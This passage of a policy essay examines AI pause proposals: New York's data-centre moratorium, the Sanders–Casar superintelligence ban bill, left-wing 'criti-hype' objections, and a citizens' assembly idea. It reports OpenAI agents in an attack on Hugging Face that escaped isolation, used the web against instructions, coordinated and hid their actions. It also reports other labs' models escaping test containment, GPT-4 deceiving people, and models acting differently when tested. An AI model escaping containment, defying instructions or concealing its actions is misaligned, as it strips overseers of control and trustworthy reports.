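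Under IEC 61508, a widely used international standard, the most critical equipment must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours of operation. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over ten years, would be about one in 900,000 per hour, which is more than a hundred times that limit and for a far worse outcome. No engineer could get a reactor approved with a safety case like that, although the two numbers measure different things and Hubinger's is a guess.

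Khlaaf's approach would also change what embedded evaluators do. Under Amodei's plan, they mainly check whether a company keeps its own promises and whether its models are aligned. A safety engineer would first ask whether OpenAI's agents needed access to the open internet. Restricting that access might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whether or not the agents were aligned. The same analysis could count discrimination or harm to workers as hazards, so it suits structural critics as well.

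The best reply is that these methods work for systems with a definite purpose, such as an aircraft's brakes. A general-purpose model writes programs, screens job applicants and advises patients, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. It might also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Alignment research exists partly because engineers using traditional methods never had to deal with equipment that might deceive its testers.

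Khlaaf could answer that engineers who can't show that a machine is safe don't get to sell it. If developers can't say what a model is for, they could license it for particular uses and prove each one safe. This standard would slow development far more than a 90-day wait if it were applied strictly to the strongest models, so an existential critic has little reason to object to it.

### Distrusting the companies and fearing the technology

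Fight for the Future, the campaign group that dismissed Amazon's 2020 moratorium as a publicity stunt, distrusts the AI companies but accepts that the technology is dangerous. People can therefore suspect Amodei's motives without thinking he is exaggerating the danger, though much of this argument assumes they can't. If AI could kill everyone, its developers' financial conflicts of interest would be more worrying.

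Someone who holds both views could support evaluators with legal powers, a public limit on the speed of development and stricter enforcement of existing law, while opposing a private deal among the companies. The choice is harder before new laws are in place. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered to delay their next models together for six months, with no government involved, an opponent of concentrated power would have to decide whether the danger justified letting three companies set the industry's pace. A temporary agreement, published in full and open to outside inspection, would be easier to accept than a general waiver, but it would probably still be illegal under the 1978 decision.

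## Bans on data centres and on superintelligence

Antitrust law limits what developers can agree among themselves, but a government can still require them to pause. Americans were debating two such pauses in 2026. New York and some local governments have stopped approving large data centres, mainly to keep electricity bills down and protect water supplies. In Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead limit what AI systems can do. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt work on the most advanced models until a new federal department has written rules.

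### New York's pause

A data centre draws a great deal of electricity, often uses water for cooling, and can be noisy, so it affects its neighbours whatever its computers are doing. In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to one planned near the city's drinking water wells. By May 2026 nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed building data centres in their area, including more than 60% of Republicans, according to a Gallup poll cited in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. About a dozen states considered pauses or bans that year. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

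New York's campaign began in December 2025, when more than 50 groups called for a moratorium. w.media's *New York imposes US's first moratorium on new hyperscale data centers* (2026) reports that two state legislators, Liz Krueger and Anna Kelles, proposed a three-year moratorium in February. Both houses passed a one-year version on 4 June. The votes were 44 to 16 and 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

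Governor Kathy Hochul had said that municipalities should decide, and it was doubtful whether she would sign. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order instead, which ISOC LIVE summarises in detail in *New York State E.O. 62*. The state's environmental department must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand any data centre that can use 50 megawatts or more, roughly the average consumption of 40,000 American homes. The order exempts applications that the department had already judged complete, and centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

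The pause ends when another state agency, the Department of Public Service, has held a public hearing and finished a study of the industry's environmental effects. Hochul has said this will take up to a year. But Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed deadline.

The legislature's bill goes further than the order in most respects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the bill defines a large data centre as one of at least 20 megawatts, so it could stop a 30-megawatt project that the order does not cover. The bill would also set rules on renewable energy and labour standards, and require the owners of large centres to fund programmes in nearby communities. But unlike the order, it exempts projects already under construction when it takes effect.

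Kelles called the order "a step in the right direction" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. However, Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that in early December the bill had still not reached the governor, and many upstate residents wanted her to sign it.

### Why New Yorkers object

Hochul's main argument is about who pays for the grid. By May 2026, companies had asked to connect data centres needing nearly 12,000 megawatts in New York, with more than 8,000 of those megawatts requested in 2025. Some of these centres will never open, but a utility may have to build power lines before it knows which.

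Suppose a utility with two million customers spends $400 million on lines and substations for a data centre that the developer then cancels. If the utility recovers the money through its rates, each customer pays an average of $200 for equipment nobody uses. Hochul has asked officials to consider a fund through which data centres would have to pay for grid improvements in advance and contribute to an insurance pool against such losses.

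The order also covers water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported the legislature's bill, called data centres "a nexus of environmental and social harms" and said they also threaten jobs and bring few benefits to working people.

Mark McManus, the president of a union of plumbers and pipefitters, opposed the moratorium, saying it did nothing but kill "good-paying union jobs". His members build data centres, while NY Renews worries about workers who may lose their jobs to the software that runs in them. A pause cannot satisfy both groups. Hochul's order tries to reduce the conflict by having the state advise towns on negotiating for local hiring, apprenticeships and union wages before they accept a project.

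Corporate power is much more prominent in a federal bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would stop the building of AI data centres nationwide. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, reports that the bill is meant to buy time for strong federal rules on AI. In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide the future of the economy, democracy and humanity. Ocasio-Cortez mentions surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. For them, stopping construction is a way to gain leverage over the whole industry. Hochul, by contrast, wants better data centres and intends to let companies build them once the state has its standards.

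### Whether a building pause would slow frontier AI

New York's pause is a small obstacle to building more compute, though someone who fears superintelligence might welcome any obstacle. At the end of 2025, data centres in the New York–New Jersey market had 657 megawatts in operation, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, the largest market. Companies can keep training models in existing data centres and can build new centres in other states.

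A size limit based on electricity also misses a lot. Suppose a company builds a centre of 49 megawatts, just below New York's threshold, and fills it with chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. That gives it 35,000 chips. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly right for a good chip from 2022, the centre can do 10^25 operations in

10^25 / (35,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 714,000 seconds

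or a little over eight days. That happens to be the amount of compute at which the Sanders–Casar bill would start to treat a model as advanced. A frontier developer might even argue that a much larger centre, used only to train and test new models, was a research facility and therefore exempt. The order's own examples of research are quantum computing and biomedicine, so the argument might well fail.

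A national moratorium on construction would do more, because the largest training runs need more and more chips and there would be fewer places to put them. It would work slowly, since existing centres would keep running and developers would look for ways to get more out of them. It would also restrict a hospital's records system or a video service that needed a new data centre for its AI, and someone worried only about loss of control has no reason to want that.

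The conditions for ending New York's pause would not reassure such a person either. A developer that paid for its own power lines, recycled its water and hired union plumbers would have met most of the objections, and could then train the most dangerous model in the world in the building.

### From a book to a bill

The demand to ban superintelligence itself became much better known in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training without being able to choose the systems' goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. They therefore want a worldwide treaty. One of their suggestions is to make it illegal to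 own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, compared with the 35,000 chips in the hypothetical New York centre.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence a month after the book. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. The preamble mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties as well as extinction, which may help explain why such different people signed. People could also sign without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of disaster, because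 the statement allows that superintelligence might one day be safe.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives its aim as to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", which fits both framings into nine words. The bill has four main parts:

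- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause on advanced AI, which begins immediately;
- a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the ban and approve advanced systems;
- a duty for the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compares these with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. California's largest fine for breaking its catastrophe law is $1 million per violation, which a frontier developer could treat as a business expense, whereas an executive could not treat 20 years in prison that way.

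The bill is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence in one respect, because scientific consensus and public support would not end its ban. Congress would have to repeal it. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that even a perfectly enforced American ban would not be enough, since a superintelligence built in China or the Emirates would be just as deadly.

### Whether existing models are already superintelligent

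The bill defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal. The first definition concerns general ability, and the second concerns the ability to take power. The wording of the first differs in an important way between the summary and the bill.

The summary defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text of the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence used a much stricter definition than either, describing systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

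On an ordinary reading of the summary, superintelligence already exists. The best models of 2026 write software, translate, summarise contracts, answer medical questions and prove theorems no human had proved. Few people can do all of this, so these models at least match most people across a broad range of tasks.

Deciding whether a model meets the bill's definition is harder, because neither version, as described, specifies which humans to compare it with. A model might, for example, beat an average adult at nine out of ten kinds of intellectual work but beat the best specialists at only four.

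| Compared with | Summary: match or exceed across a broad range | Bill: beat humans in most domains |
|---|---|---|
| An average adult | Banned | Banned |
| The best specialists | Arguable | Allowed |

The result also depends on which domains the officials choose. If they split mathematics into five subjects and left out teaching, negotiation and patient care, the same model might beat the specialists too.

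Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If Astra met OpenAI's definition of that term, which concerns most economically valuable work, it also came very close to meeting the bill's definition. Had the bill been law, Astra's developers could have faced criminal prosecution.

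Sanders and Casar evidently don't intend this. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But a prosecutor would have to apply the bill as written. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and a developer facing the corporate death penalty would ask them to.

If a court decided that existing models were superintelligent, the bill would forbid companies from offering them, and the new department would have to "supervise the destruction" of the systems. Some structural critics might be pleased, but hundreds of millions of people would lose a tool they use, including patients, small businesses and students who had chosen to use it.

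The rule about taking power covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which in the summary includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Nobody can test for this ability directly. Officials would have to infer it from narrower abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and running a long project in secret, and they would disagree about how much of each was enough.

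Structural critics should nonetheless like this rule more than any other part of the definition, because it applies regardless of the system's goals. The bill would ban a perfectly obedient AI that could overthrow the government for its owner, just as it would ban one with hidden goals. It would therefore forbid the main tool in Forethought's account of a coup, provided officials recognised it in time.

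Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence. These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for officials to watch. If deceiving humans is enough for a ban, even GPT-4 would probably have qualified, because Häggström's examples of its deceptive behaviour date from 2024 or earlier. The precursors are good reasons to inspect a model more closely, but treating them as grounds for a ban would outlaw much of the industry.

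The pause on advanced AI avoids most of these difficulties because it is defined by training compute, which a company can calculate before it starts and an inspector can check. It covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of California's threshold and about the same as the EU's. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at around twice that amount, so the pause would apply to almost any system a frontier developer wanted to train.

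A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^25 in three years, and soon afterwards anyone could train one without a permit. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more and more ordinary businesses under its control.

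### What ends each pause

| Pause | What it restricts | Who can end it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | State permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more | The Department of Public Service, or the governor by withdrawing the order | A finished environmental study |
| New York's bill | Certain permits for data centres, with lower size limits | The legislature, if it wants to act early | One year passes |
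| Federal pause on advanced AI | Development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | The new department | Full staffing and clear rules |
| Federal ban on superintelligence | Systems with certain abilities | Congress, through a new law | None |

A president who disliked regulation would normally obstruct a new agency by leaving its posts empty, but under the condition for ending the federal pause, doing so would prolong the pause. To let developers resume work, such a president would have to staff the department quickly and have it write the weakest rules that still counted as clear.

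After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. These rules would be a much stronger check than the outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman have accepted, because the department could refuse permission. They might also protect the largest developers, which can afford lawyers and already have models to sell. A newcomer could not train a competitor during the pause and would need a charter afterwards. The department's officials might also hope to work for the companies they supervised, which is how regulatory capture usually happens.

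Charters could still give structural critics much of what they want if Congress made them conditional on labour standards and tests for discrimination. The published summary mentions neither. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes subverting shutdown commands and launching unauthorised cyberattacks, but a model that rejected Black job applicants because of their race would pass a check against that list. Sanders has addressed ownership in a separate bill from June 2026, which would finance a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

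### When the work moves elsewhere

Opponents of both pauses say the work will go to places with fewer rules. Kate Boicourt, who directs the Environmental Defense Fund's work in New York, makes this point about towns and uses it to argue for state-wide standards. The same reasoning applies to states, since a company that cannot build near Buffalo can try Ohio or Virginia.

For New York's purposes, this matters less than it seems, because New Yorkers keep their water, their quiet and their $200 if a data centre moves to Virginia. Virginians unfairly bear the harm instead, but New York still protects its own residents. Climate change is the exception, because carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, and the move could increase emissions if the new site used dirtier electricity.

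Superintelligence is different because its danger isn't confined to the area around a data centre. If an American ban drove development to China, Americans would face the same risk of extinction and would lose their influence over how developers handled it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The day before Casar's bill came out, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China.

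Work cannot easily move abroad, however, because frontier training needs specialised chips, experienced researchers and a lot of money, and the United States has a large share of all three. The bill would also have the government use export controls and diplomacy to stop others from catching up. A six-month American pause might therefore shrink the country's lead only slightly. A permanent ban is harder to defend on these grounds because any lead eventually runs out, so it depends on the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted from the start.

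### Allies and doubters

Several people who build AI support the bill. In Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, says that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

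Not everyone who fears superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He prefers an enforceable deal between the United States and China. The bill had little chance in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Its chances should be better after the Democratic victories in November, but Trump could veto it.

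Sanders has also looked for allies on the right. On 15 September he spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation. The Associated Press reported, in an article carried by Fortune, that he attended an AI conference that week alongside Republicans including Bannon, presumably the same conference. Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, a nationalist, agree on little about wages, immigration or race, but they can both oppose superintelligence because a ban doesn't require them to agree on what AI should be for. A law on algorithmic discrimination would require that agreement, and would probably split them at once.

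### The argument on the left

Many of Sanders's usual supporters think he has fallen for the industry's advertising. They call this "criti-hype", a term the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, describes Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps the most vocal people making this argument about AI. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* treats talk of existential risk as part of a scam built around an elaborate form of autocomplete.

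After the news in September, the writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game that technology executives had played for more than a decade. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, said he was still confused about how AI would kill literally everyone, and asked what the mechanism was.

Leigh Phillips answers with the story of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers wrongly conclude from several false alarms that no wolf will ever come. He admits that earlier panics were unfounded, such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But he thinks people should look at the evidence about AI itself, and he starts with the attack on Hugging Face. In his account, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and had explicit instructions not to use the web. They got out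 anyway, worked together and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that models of theirs had also escaped containment during tests.

He also points out that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. They include independent academics, whistleblowers, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about AI's effects on the banking system.

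This is a good reply to Seymour, because a public relations campaign doesn't explain why a central banker would join in. It is a less complete reply to Robinson, because Bailey was warning about banks, and even a severe banking crisis is not extinction. Phillips seems aware of the gap, since he argues only that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics accept, and says one can agree without finding extinction especially plausible. Robinson's question about the mechanism concerns the step in Carlsmith's argument with the least direct evidence. An escape from a test environment is much better evidence for the earlier steps.

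If Bender and Hanna are right that the technology is only autocomplete, a moratorium on data centres is still worth having, because autocomplete uses as much water and electricity as anything else that runs on the same chips. A ban on superintelligence would then forbid something nobody can build, and Congress would endorse the companies' exaggerated claims by passing it. That would be embarrassing but would do little harm, apart from the political effort. If Phillips is right and the left campaigns only against data centres, it could win cleaner water and lower bills without reducing the larger danger. Since either side could be badly wrong, supporting both pauses, which Sanders has sponsored, looks like the safer choice for someone who is unsure.

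### Letting a citizens' assembly decide

Under every proposal so far, officials or politicians decide when development can continue. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly instead. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually picked by lottery, hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. The proposed assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both developers and national governments.

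American companies say they can't slow down because their competitors won't, and the American government says it can't make them because China won't slow down. Many people regard this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a "stag hunt", named after a story by Rousseau, in which cooperation depends on trust. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he doubts that the others will stay.

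Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. The table shows what one country gets.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3, so slowing down is the better choice when p is above 75%. A country that thinks p is 50% will race, but it will slow down voluntarily if it becomes convinced that p is 80%.

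Landemore and Tang think two things could provide that confidence: a way to check what everyone is doing, and a witness whom all sides believe. The embedded evaluators could do some of the checking. But the developers engage them and choose the risk thresholds, so the evaluators' reports would not reassure a competitor, much less the Chinese government. An assembly that belonged to nobody might reassure both.

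Whether this would work depends on the number in the bottom left of the table. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, and a witness cannot help. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that he sees the game this way. Someone who accepts the existential framing would answer that he overestimates the value of winning, because the winner would die with everyone else. Changing what leaders believe about superintelligence might help instead, but an assembly could contribute to that only if leaders listened to it.

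An assembly chosen by lottery and independent of national governments would also need somebody to carry out its decisions. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and opponents could easily describe the assembly that way. The Chinese government would be no more willing to let such an assembly set its technology policy.

Structural critics have the most to gain from the proposal, because a fair lottery would give a data labeller in Nairobi the same chance of a seat in the assembly as an executive in San Francisco. The risk for people with the existential framing is that an assembly, after hearing all the evidence, might choose faster AI development in order to cure diseases. Those who had asked for democratic control to slow development would then have to accept the decision or explain why the public should not decide after all.
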